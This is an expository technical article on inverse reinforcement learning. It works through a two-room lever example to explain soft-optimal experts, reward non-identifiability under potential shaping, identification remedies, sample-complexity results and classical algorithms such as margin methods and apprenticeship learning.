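# Inverse reinforcement learning and Inverse Preference Learning: inferring rewards from behaviour and from comparisons

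## What problem does inverse reinforcement learning solve?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of using observations of an expert's behaviour to infer the reward function the expert is pursuing. A reward function gives each state and action a number that measures how good that step is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead takes the behaviour as data and infers the reward function. The name covers both the problem and the algorithms for solving it. The expert can be a pilot, a shopper, an animal or another program.

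### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning both model decision-making as a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent, or decision-maker, can do there. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The reward function r(s,a) scores taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as 0.5 if it comes one step later and as 0.25 if it comes two steps later.

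A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) measures how well a policy does: it is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward when the agent follows π. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π only afterwards. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the two together:

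Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states. Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions, weighted by how often π picks each. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible from every state, so it always takes a best action, and V(s) is then the largest Q(s,a).

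### Two rooms and four levers

An example world has two rooms, A and B, with two levers in each. The left lever keeps the agent in the room and the right lever moves it to the other one. Pressing the left lever in B gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

Start in B. Pressing left for ever pays 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2, and no other plan does better, so V(B) = 2. In A nothing pays. The best plan there is to press right and be in B one step later, which is worth 0.5 × 2, so V(A) = 1. The Bellman equation gives the rest:

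- Q(A, left) = 0 + 0.5 × V(A) = 0.5
- Q(A, right) = 0 + 0.5 × V(B) = 1
- Q(B, left) = 1 + 0.5 × V(B) = 2
- Q(B, right) = 0 + 0.5 × V(A) = 0.5

The optimal policy presses the lever with the larger number in each room, which is right in A and left in B. These values assume the agent follows that policy, and the rooms have lower values under a worse policy. For an agent that presses levers at random, V(A) is only 0.25 and V(B) is 0.75.

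### Hiding the reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner doesn't know the reward. It knows the rooms, what each lever does and the discount, and has a record of an expert who presses right in A and left in B. From this it must infer what the expert was trying to achieve. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem generally. The learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward, along with either the expert's policy or a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. It must then find the reward that best explains the policy or demonstrations. In practice the learner nearly always has demonstrations, because hardly anyone can write out what an expert would do in every situation. The classical version also gives the learner the transition probabilities.

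Most of the difficulty lies in defining which reward "best explains" the expert's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it is always a valid answer unless something rules it out. Inferring a reward also requires an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on it, called the behavioural model. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) starts from this requirement. The simplest behavioural model assumes that the expert is perfectly optimal.

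More fundamentally, IRL assumes that every expert it studies has a reward function. This assumption relies on the "reward hypothesis", which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes as the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. According to the overview, whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

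Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, rather than copying the behaviour directly, mostly because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer could give a reward of +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic ahead and −1 for each that does the opposite. But the car also has to keep a safe distance from the car in front and avoid cutting off the one behind, so the designer has to weigh these goals against each other, usually by trial and error. A good driver's behaviour already reflects a suitable balance between them.

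Sometimes people want to know the reward itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions health economists who study physicians' treatment decisions to quantify how they implicitly weigh risk against benefit. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who introduced a Bayesian version of IRL, also treat learning the rewards as a goal in itself, separate from training an agent to do the task.

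A reward may also remain useful after a change of conditions that makes a policy fail. Suppose someone rewires the levers so that left now moves the agent and right keeps it in place. A learner that copies the expert keeps pressing right in A, so it stays there forever and earns nothing. A learner that has the reward can solve the new problem from scratch and will press left in both rooms, which is worth 2/3 from A and 4/3 from B. This works only if the learner found the correct reward. The all-zero reward, which explained the expert's behaviour just as well, would not help.

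### Where the problem came from

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of this problem in 1964. He called it the inverse problem of optimal control theory: given a control law, find all the performance indices for which it is optimal. In the vocabulary above, a control law is a policy, and a performance index corresponds to the reward, though it is usually a loss, so smaller is better. Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and a quadratic loss. His central result is that a stable control law is optimal for some such loss exactly when its "return difference", a measure of how feedback acts on signals of each frequency, has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. Some stable control laws are therefore not optimal for any loss in that class. The term has since changed meaning, and Arora and Doshi use "inverse optimal control"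 for learning a map from states to actions, which need not recover any hidden reward.

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) brought the problem into economics by studying the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. In Rust's model, the state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, and the action is to replace the engine or keep it. Rust had figures for the cost of a replacement, but not Zurcher's own estimate of the cost of an unexpected breakdown, including the lost goodwill of stranded passengers. He set out to infer the costs of running an ageing engine from the timing of replacements on 104 of the buses.

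Rust could make a simple inference of this kind from the raw data. Replacing an engine cost about 25 per cent more on the newer buses than on the 1975 ones, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust reasoned that if Zurcher was behaving sensibly, operating and maintenance costs must have risen faster on the newer buses. In a footnote, he called this solving the "inverse" problem, because the existing maintenance literature derived an optimal replacement strategy from an objective, while he worked from observed replacements back to the objective. He also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all, and rejected a discount factor of 0 in favour of 0.9999. The evidence was weak (p = 0.053), and a later recoding of the model and data revealed errors and raised the p-value to 0.078.

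The machine-learning version of the problem, and its name, date from the end of the 1990s. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, asked how to determine the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs and a model of the physical environment. Russell had living creatures in mind as well as robots, and the three-page abstract cites studies of horses' gaits and foraging bees, along with an essay by Rust. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for picking one. Two of the algorithms need the expert's entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell also called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and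 transferable definition of the task", which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes when introducing the subject.

### Experts who are only mostly optimal

Assuming that experts always act optimally is awkward, because real experts are inconsistent. If the expert in the two rooms presses left in A even once, no reward that makes right strictly better in A can explain the recorded behaviour. The learner must then conclude that the two levers are equally good in A, which is surely the wrong conclusion to draw from one mistake.

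The usual fix is to assume that better actions are more likely, but that every action has a nonzero probability. One way to get this behaviour is to add an entropy bonus to the reward at each step and assume that the expert maximises the total. The bonus, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out the expert's choices are. With two levers, it is 0 for an agent that always presses the same one and log 2, about 0.69, for an agent that chooses uniformly at random. The policy that maximises this total is the soft-optimal policy.

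Its form follows from a short calculation. In a given state, the agent picks probabilities π(a|s) that maximise Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H, subject to their adding up to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 = c, with the same constant c for every action. So log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) up to a constant, and each probability is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

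Putting these probabilities back into the expression gives the maximum itself, which is the new value of the state:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

The Q-function still satisfies Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], which with this V is the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the optimal case only in replacing the maximum with the log of a sum of exponentials. This smoothed maximum is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. Kang shows that the equation has exactly one bounded solution, which a computer can find by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so in the two rooms the error at least halves.

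There the solution is V(A) ≈ 1.76 and V(B) ≈ 2.46. Both are higher than before because they now include the entropy bonus.

| Room and lever | Reward | Q, optimal | Q, soft-optimal | Probability, soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| A, right | 0 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| B, left | 1 | 2 | 2.23 | 0.79 |
| B, right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The soft-optimal expert presses right in A with probability 0.59 and left in B with probability 0.79. With two actions, these probabilities depend only on the gap between the actions' Q-values, which is about 0.35 in A and 1.35 in B. The expert often chooses the worse action because a reward of 1 is small next to the entropy bonus. If left in B gave a reward of 10, the same formula would have the expert pressing right in A more than 99 per cent of the time. A perfectly optimal expert would behave identically in both cases,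 whereas a soft-optimal expert's behaviour carries some information about how large the rewards are as well as where they lie.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice models, the family to which Rust's study belongs, the agent optimises perfectly, but each action also carries a random bonus or penalty that only the agent sees. Zurcher, for example, may have had reasons to keep an engine another month that he didn't record in the diary. If these hidden terms follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values, then the probability that a given action is the best one is exactly the exponential formula above. Kang proves that when the hidden terms have unit scale and zero mean, and the entropy bonus in the other model has weight one, the same reward produces the same Q-function, policy and distribution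 of observed trajectories in both models. No amount of such data can therefore distinguish an expert who likes to vary their actions from one who optimises perfectly for partly unrecorded reasons.

### Copying, inferring and comparing

Behaviour cloning, one of two methods closely related to IRL, starts from the same demonstrations but uses no reward. It trains a policy by supervised learning to copy the expert's actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the example of learning to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas an IRL method would try to identify the key features of the expert's trajectories. In the two rooms, a clone of the soft-optimal expert learns only to press right in A 59 per cent of the time and left in B 79 per cent of the time. IRL looks for a reward that would make an expert act that way.

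The other related approach fits a reward to preference comparisons, so nobody needs to demonstrate the task well. A judge looks at two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour, and says which is better. The learner then searches for a reward under which the preferred segments tend to score higher. Someone who has never pressed a lever could still say that two left presses in B are better than two left presses in A. The usual procedure is to train an explicit reward model on these labels, then use reinforcement learning to optimise behaviour for that reward.

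Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), the algorithm that Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, proposed, belongs with the comparison methods by its data and with IRL by its mathematics. It learns from preference labels and needs no expert demonstrations. What it takes from IRL is the Bellman equation solved for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

In the optimal two-room solution, Q(B, left) is 2 and the next state is B again, so the reward is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, as it should be. For right in A, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. For a fixed policy, the Q-function therefore determines the reward. Hejna and Sadigh use this to adjust a Q-function directly until the reward it implies agrees with the judge's preferences, which removes the need for a separate reward network. Despite its name, IPL does not solve the problem Russell posed in 1998, because it does not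 infer what an expert's own behaviour was meant to achieve.

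## How much of a reward can behaviour reveal?

A learner that knows an expert's policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor, still can't work out the expert's reward, because many rewards lead to the same policy. Watching the expert for longer doesn't help to choose between them. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability, or partial identifiability, since behaviour does rule out some rewards. How many remain depends on the assumed model of how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward.

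### Perfectly optimal experts

Ng and Russell's condition for a reward to make a policy optimal takes only a few lines to derive, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It covers rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. In every state, the expert's action must have a Q-value at least as large as any other action's. R(s) is part of every Q-value in that state, so it cancels, which leaves

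Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

for every state s and action a. Both sums run over the next state s′, and V is the value function of the expert's policy. In words, the expert's action must lead to states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. V is itself a weighted sum of rewards, so these are linear inequalities in R.

In the two rooms the expert goes to B and stays there, so V(B) = 2R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + R(B). The inequalities reduce to V(B) ≥ V(A), which holds exactly when R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfy this condition, as do 5 and 5.01, or minus a million and 0. Zero in both rooms also satisfies it, because every inequality then holds with equality. We can therefore infer from a perfectly optimal expert's behaviour that B is no worse than A, but not how much better it is.

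Requiring the expert's actions to be strictly better than the alternatives excludes the zero reward, but this doesn't help much if the reward can also depend on actions. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else makes every expert strictly optimal. This is behaviour cloning written as a reward function, and it contains no information about what the expert was trying to achieve.

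Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that some differences between rewards, such as scale, never change the optimal policy. Other differences change it, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached, where the learner has no behaviour to learn from.

### Soft-optimal experts

A soft-optimal expert reveals more, because the probabilities of the worse actions show how much worse they are. What remains hidden has an exact description. Two rewards r and r̃ give the same soft-optimal policy if and only if some function Φ of the state, called a potential, satisfies

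r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

in every state and for every action. Changing a reward in this way is potential shaping. The agent receives Φ(s) when it acts in a state, and pays the discounted potential of the state it moves to. It gets that payment back at the next step. Over a whole trajectory everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

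The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this result in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for experts with an entropy bonus. Kang gives a full proof of one direction, that shaping leaves the policy unchanged. Let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r, and try Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) as a solution for r̃. Adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in a state raises the log of the sum of exponentials by Φ(s), so Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Then

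r̃(s,a) + γ E[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)] + γ E[V(s′)] + γ E[Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

The right-hand side is Q̃(s,a), so Q̃ solves the soft Bellman equation for r̃, which has only one bounded solution. The new action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s,a) + Φ(s)). The factor exp Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and the policy is unchanged.

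For the other direction, suppose r₁ and r₂ give the same policy π. A soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting this into the Bellman equation and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

This holds for r₁ with its value function V₁ and for r₂ with V₂. Both equations contain the same log π(a|s) term, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, so r₁ differs from r₂ by a shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

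The last formula also gives every reward that fits. As Cao and colleagues point out, replacing V with any function of the state gives a reward that has that value function and produces the observed policy. The policy therefore carries no information about the value function. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers and leaves n unknowns, one for each state. In the two rooms there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, leaving two unknowns.

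If the potential is 0 in room A and 2 in room B, the reward for pressing right in A becomes 0 + 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, and the reward for pressing left in B becomes 1 + 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. The shaped reward looks quite different from the true one, but the expert behaves the same way under both.

| Room and lever | True reward | Shaped reward | Soft-optimal Q, true | Soft-optimal Q, shaped | Probability, both |
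|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| A, right | 0 | −1 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| B, left | 1 | 2 | 2.23 | 4.23 | 0.79 |
| B, right | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.88 | 0.21 |

Under the shaped reward, both levers in B give the same immediate reward, and the expert prefers left there only because it leads back to B. Under the true reward, left also gives a larger immediate reward. The expert behaves the same way in both cases, so its behaviour can't reveal which reward it has. This calculation assumes the weight on the entropy bonus is known. If it isn't, the scale of the rewards is ambiguous too, because multiplying the reward and the weight by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged.

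### What goes wrong when the levers change

Now someone swaps where the levers in B lead and leaves A unchanged. Pressing left in B still gives a reward of 1 but sends the agent to A, while pressing right gives no reward and keeps the agent in B. An agent that maximises the true reward presses left in B, returns by pressing right in A, and repeats. Starting from B, this earns 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3.

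An agent that maximises the shaped reward expects 2 from either lever in B. The right lever now keeps it in B, where it can collect another 2 at the next step, so it values pressing right forever at 4 and pressing left at only 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. It therefore presses right forever and earns a true reward of 0. The demonstrations did not reveal this problem, because the shaped reward fitted them perfectly.

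The failure is consistent with *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), in which Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, it is the only change certain to do so when one knows nothing about the environment. Their shaping term depends on the transition from one state to the next, so it changes when an action starts leading somewhere else. If the shaping term were recomputed after the swap, it would give 3 for left in B and 1 for right, and the agent would behave correctly. A learner that stores one number for each state and action keeps using a reward that depends on the old dynamics.

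Economists know this danger from Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of policy evaluation, which Cao and colleagues cite as a reason to want the actual reward. Lucas argued that people change how they make decisions when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to past decisions can't predict how they will respond to a new policy. The ambiguity matters less for other purposes, such as imitation. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that recovering an expert's true intentions is necessary for understanding the expert's preferences but not for imitating the expert.

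### Fixing the reward of one action

Magnac and Thesmar solve this problem by assuming that the learner already knows the reward of one action in every state. Economists call this action the anchor action. Kang explains that in Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification. One known reward per state supplies exactly the n missing numbers.

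In the two rooms, take right to pay 0 in both. The expert presses right with probability 0.59 in A and 0.21 in B. Since log π(right|s) = Q(s, right) − V(s), and Q(s, right) is now just the discounted value of the other room, the values have to satisfy

- V(A) = 0.5 V(B) − log 0.59 = 0.5 V(B) + 0.528
- V(B) = 0.5 V(A) − log 0.21 = 0.5 V(A) + 1.561

The solution is V(A) ≈ 1.74 and V(B) ≈ 2.43. For left in B, the Q-value is V(B) + log 0.79 ≈ 2.20, and subtracting the discounted value of B gives a reward of about 0.98. The same steps give about −0.02 for left in A. With unrounded probabilities, the learner recovers the true rewards of exactly 1 and 0 without observing any payoffs.

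It did so only because the true reward for right is 0. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which policies the model can fit. This also means that no demonstration from this environment can show that the anchor is wrong. Suppose the shaped reward in the table had been the true one, with right giving −1 in A and 2 in B. The action probabilities would have been the same, so the learner would have recovered the same reward of 1 for left in B and 0 elsewhere. After the swap, it would have moved back and forth between the rooms for a return of 2 starting from B, whereas always pressing right would have given 4.

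### Watching the expert under other conditions

Another remedy is to collect demonstrations from a second environment. If the same expert, with the same reward, also acts with B's levers swapped, the learner gets a second family of rewards that fit, and the true reward must lie in both families. For any other candidate in both, let Φ be the potential that separates it from the true reward in the old environment, and Ψ the corresponding potential in the new one. Because A's levers haven't changed, Φ and Ψ must be equal in both rooms. For left in B, the old shaping term is Φ(B) − 0.5 Φ(B) and the new one is Φ(B) − 0.5 Φ(A). These agree only if Φ(A) = Φ(B). The potential is then constant, so it adds the same number to every reward, which changes no decision.

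Cao and colleagues prove in general that two environments are enough to find the reward up to a constant, provided their transitions or discount factors differ sufficiently. This means that no non-constant potential in one environment produces the same change in rewards as a non-constant potential in the other. In the two rooms, changing only the discount factor, say from 0.5 to 0.9, would be enough. In practice the condition has to hold with some margin, because when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

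A deadline can play the same role. On its last press, the expert weighs only immediate rewards. It presses left in B with probability 0.73, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and has no preference in A. One press earlier, its choice in A depends on how much better it is to make the last press in B than in A, which links the rewards of the two rooms. Two presses are therefore enough here to find every reward up to a constant. The general result of Cao and colleagues requires a reward that doesn't change over time, a known payoff at the end, and actions with sufficiently varied effects. The learner also needs many separate runs to estimate the policy at each distance from the deadline.

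Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments the expert acts in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed list of dynamics. For each, the method calculates how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a change in each part of the reward. Shaping changes produce no response. After a warm-up that goes through the list in turn, the learner picks the dynamics expected to give the most information about the parts of the reward it has estimated least precisely. With n demonstrations, the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the list's length. Dynamics outside the list can have an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the listed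 dynamics reveal.

Villin and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training dynamics, then tested it on 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the evenly diverse sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two training dynamics, while in the unevenly diverse sets some pairs were much closer than others.

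| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning from one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With a single training environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying the expert, contrary to the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. In evenly diverse sets of environments, seeing several mattered much more than choosing carefully among them, but in uneven sets the choice made a real difference. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, active choice without the warm-up needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where the expert wanders at random and so reveals that all the states it can reach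 have the same reward. The version without the warm-up did best throughout, but the guarantee covers only the version with it. All the problems were small enough to solve exactly, and the learner knew the weight on the expert's entropy bonus.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The learner can also assume that the reward depends only on where the agent is, not on what it does there. This rules out most shaping, because a shaping term usually differs between actions that lead to different places. In the two rooms, Φ(s) − 0.5 E[Φ(s′)] is the same for both levers only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), so the learner would know a state-only reward up to a constant. AIRL, a neural-network method for separating reward from shaping, relies on this assumption.

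But the restriction may be false, as it is for the lever expert. If the reward depended only on the room, the immediate reward would cancel when comparing two levers in the same room, and the expert would choose the lever leading to B with the same probability from either room. The actual probabilities are 0.59 from A and 0.79 from B, so no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues show that, in general, a state-only reward fits a policy exactly when a certain system of linear equations has a solution. With many states and actions, the system has far more equations than unknowns, so for most policies it has no solution.

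Even when the reward does depend only on the state, behaviour doesn't always determine it up to a constant. For example, a knight on a chessboard alternates between white and black squares. If we add 1 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1/γ from that of every black one, the extra 1 on a white square cancels the discounted loss of 1/γ at the next step. This happens whatever moves the knight makes, so its behaviour can't reveal the change. To rule out such cases, Cao and colleagues require that a chain of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both of them in one step from the same state. If the transitions are deterministic, or the actions are varied enough, this condition is necessary and sufficient for finding a state-only reward up to a constant. The two rooms meet the condition because the levers in A lead to both.

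### How many demonstrations are enough?

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the expert's probabilities exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from a finite number of demonstrations, n. Earlier bounds on how badly the learned behaviour could fit the expert's shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting the bound to a tenth took a hundred times as much data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves the rate to 1/n for a soft-optimal model whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the same reduction takes about ten times as much data. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, and when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

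The faster rate doesn't remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error in the weights by how much it matters to the expert's behaviour, so an error equivalent to potential shaping counts as zero. They show that the learner quickly finds what the demonstrations can reveal. They also extend the shaping theorem from finite problems to continuous states and actions.

The problem is harder if the learner wants every reward that fits the behaviour. When the expert is perfectly optimal, these rewards form the feasible reward set, which Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues introduced in 2021. Reporting the whole set avoids an arbitrary choice, but Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that learning it can require at least as many observations of the expert as there are states. Their proof uses a one-step problem that works like S rooms with two levers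 each. The left lever gives the same unknown reward θ in every room, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the right lever gives 0. If the expert presses left in every room, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If the expert presses right in just one room, only θ = 0 fits, because a positive θ would make right the worse choice in that room and a negative θ would make left the worse choice in the others. A learner that has seen the expert press left in every room but one can't tell which case it is in. Learning the whole set is therefore impractical for a problem like driving, which has a continuous range of states.

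The example also suggests that the feasible set is too strict. If θ is 1 and the agent starts in a random room, the expert who presses right in one room out of a thousand loses only 0.001 on average, yet the feasible set excludes θ = 1 just as it would for an expert who always pressed right. Lazzati and colleagues therefore grade each reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible performance under it. Their algorithm checks whether the shortfall under a candidate reward is small enough. In problems with suitable linear structure, the number of samples it needs to learn the dynamics depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The zero reward still gets a perfect grade because no expert can fall short under it, so the method can check a proposed reward but can't pick one.

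Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest keeping all the rewards that fit the data and choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across them. Most existing methods pick one reward that fits and treat it as the true one, without estimating the loss if it is wrong. The learner can also use the worst-case loss to judge whether it needs more information before it acts.

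In the two-room example, suppose the learner has seen the soft-optimal expert, knows that every reward lies between −1 and 2, and must choose one lever per room after the swap, starting from B. One reward that fits gives 1 for left in A, 2 for right in A, 1 for left in B and −1 for right in B. If this were the true reward, pressing right in B forever would be worth −2 and moving back and forth would be worth 8/3, so pressing right would lose 14/3. Moving back and forth loses at most 2, which happens under the shaped reward from the table. No other choice of levers has a smaller worst-case loss, so the cautious learner moves back and forth, which also happens to be best for the true reward. If the learner had known that rewards lie between 0 and 1, only the true reward would have fitted.

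Finding the cautious choice is harder in larger problems, and whether it is feasible depends on the task. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles only one kind of task, estimating how much better one policy is than another.

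## How do the classical methods choose one reward among the many that fit?

Since many rewards fit any expert's behaviour, a method that returns only one needs a rule for choosing it. The classical methods, most of which date from 1987 to 2010, differ in that rule and in what they assume about the expert. Nearly all need the transition probabilities, and most treat the reward as a weighted sum of features and learn the weights. A feature is a number that describes a state or an action, such as 1 if a car has just hit another one and 0 if it hasn't.

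### Making the expert's actions clearly best

Ng and Russell's first algorithm assumes that the expert is perfectly optimal and that the learner knows the expert's whole policy. For each state, it computes the gap between the Q-value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action. It chooses the reward that maximises the sum of these gaps minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

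Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the two additions to the basic idea. The rewards need an upper limit, because otherwise doubling them all would double the gaps and there would be no best answer. The λ penalty favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states.

Suppose each of the two rooms has its own reward between −1 and 1, whichever lever the agent presses. From either room, the expert's lever leads to B and the other lever leads to A. The gap in each room is therefore 0.5 × (V(B) − V(A)), which equals 0.5 × (R(B) − R(A)), and the two gaps add up to R(B) − R(A). If λ is below 1, the programme returns 1 for B and −1 for A, the widest gap the limits allow. If λ is above 1, the penalty outweighs the gap and the programme returns zero for both. The expert's behaviour implies only that B is no worse than A. The rest of the result comes from the designer's choice of limits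 and penalty, and Ng and Russell present the rule as a heuristic in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Later margin methods kept the idea but changed the margin required. In the maximum margin planning of Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), the expert's behaviour must earn more reward than an alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between the two behaviours. The method still works badly when no reward makes the expert's behaviour both optimal and much better than everything else. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this happens often, either because the expert makes mistakes or because the model leaves out something the expert cared about.

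### Matching the expert's features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) sets the easier goal of finding a policy that earns as much of the true reward as the expert does, even if the learner never identifies that reward.

They assume that the true reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of known features with values between 0 and 1, and w is a list of unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

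μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy from the start is simply w·μ(π). If a learner's policy has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

The two policies therefore earn almost the same reward for every allowed w, so the learner doesn't need to know which w is right. The expert doesn't have to be optimal either, but if the expert is mediocre, the learner is only guaranteed to perform close to that level.

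To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and planning for it:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

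Step 2 is the calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points, here the expert's feature expectations and those of the learner's policies. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that replaces this step with a geometric projection. It converged slightly faster in their tests on a 128-by-128 grid.

In the two-room example, if the features record which room the agent is in, the feature expectations are the discounted numbers of visits to A and B. For an optimal expert who starts in A, these are (1, 1). If the learner's first policy always presses left, it never leaves A, and its feature expectations are (2, 0). Weights of about −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B give the widest margin between the expert and this policy. The optimal policy for those weights goes to B and stays there, as the expert does, so the margin falls to zero and the loop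 stops.

With the soft-optimal expert, the feature expectations are about (1.35, 0.65), which lie on the line between (2, 0) and (1, 1). The loop finds the same two policies and stops, but neither matches the expert. Abbeel and Ng mix them by tossing a weighted coin once at the start. With probability 0.65 the learner goes to B and stays there, and otherwise it never leaves A. On average this mixture matches the expert's visits exactly, so it earns the same average reward as the expert under any reward that depends only on the room. But no single run looks much like the expert, who keeps moving between the rooms.

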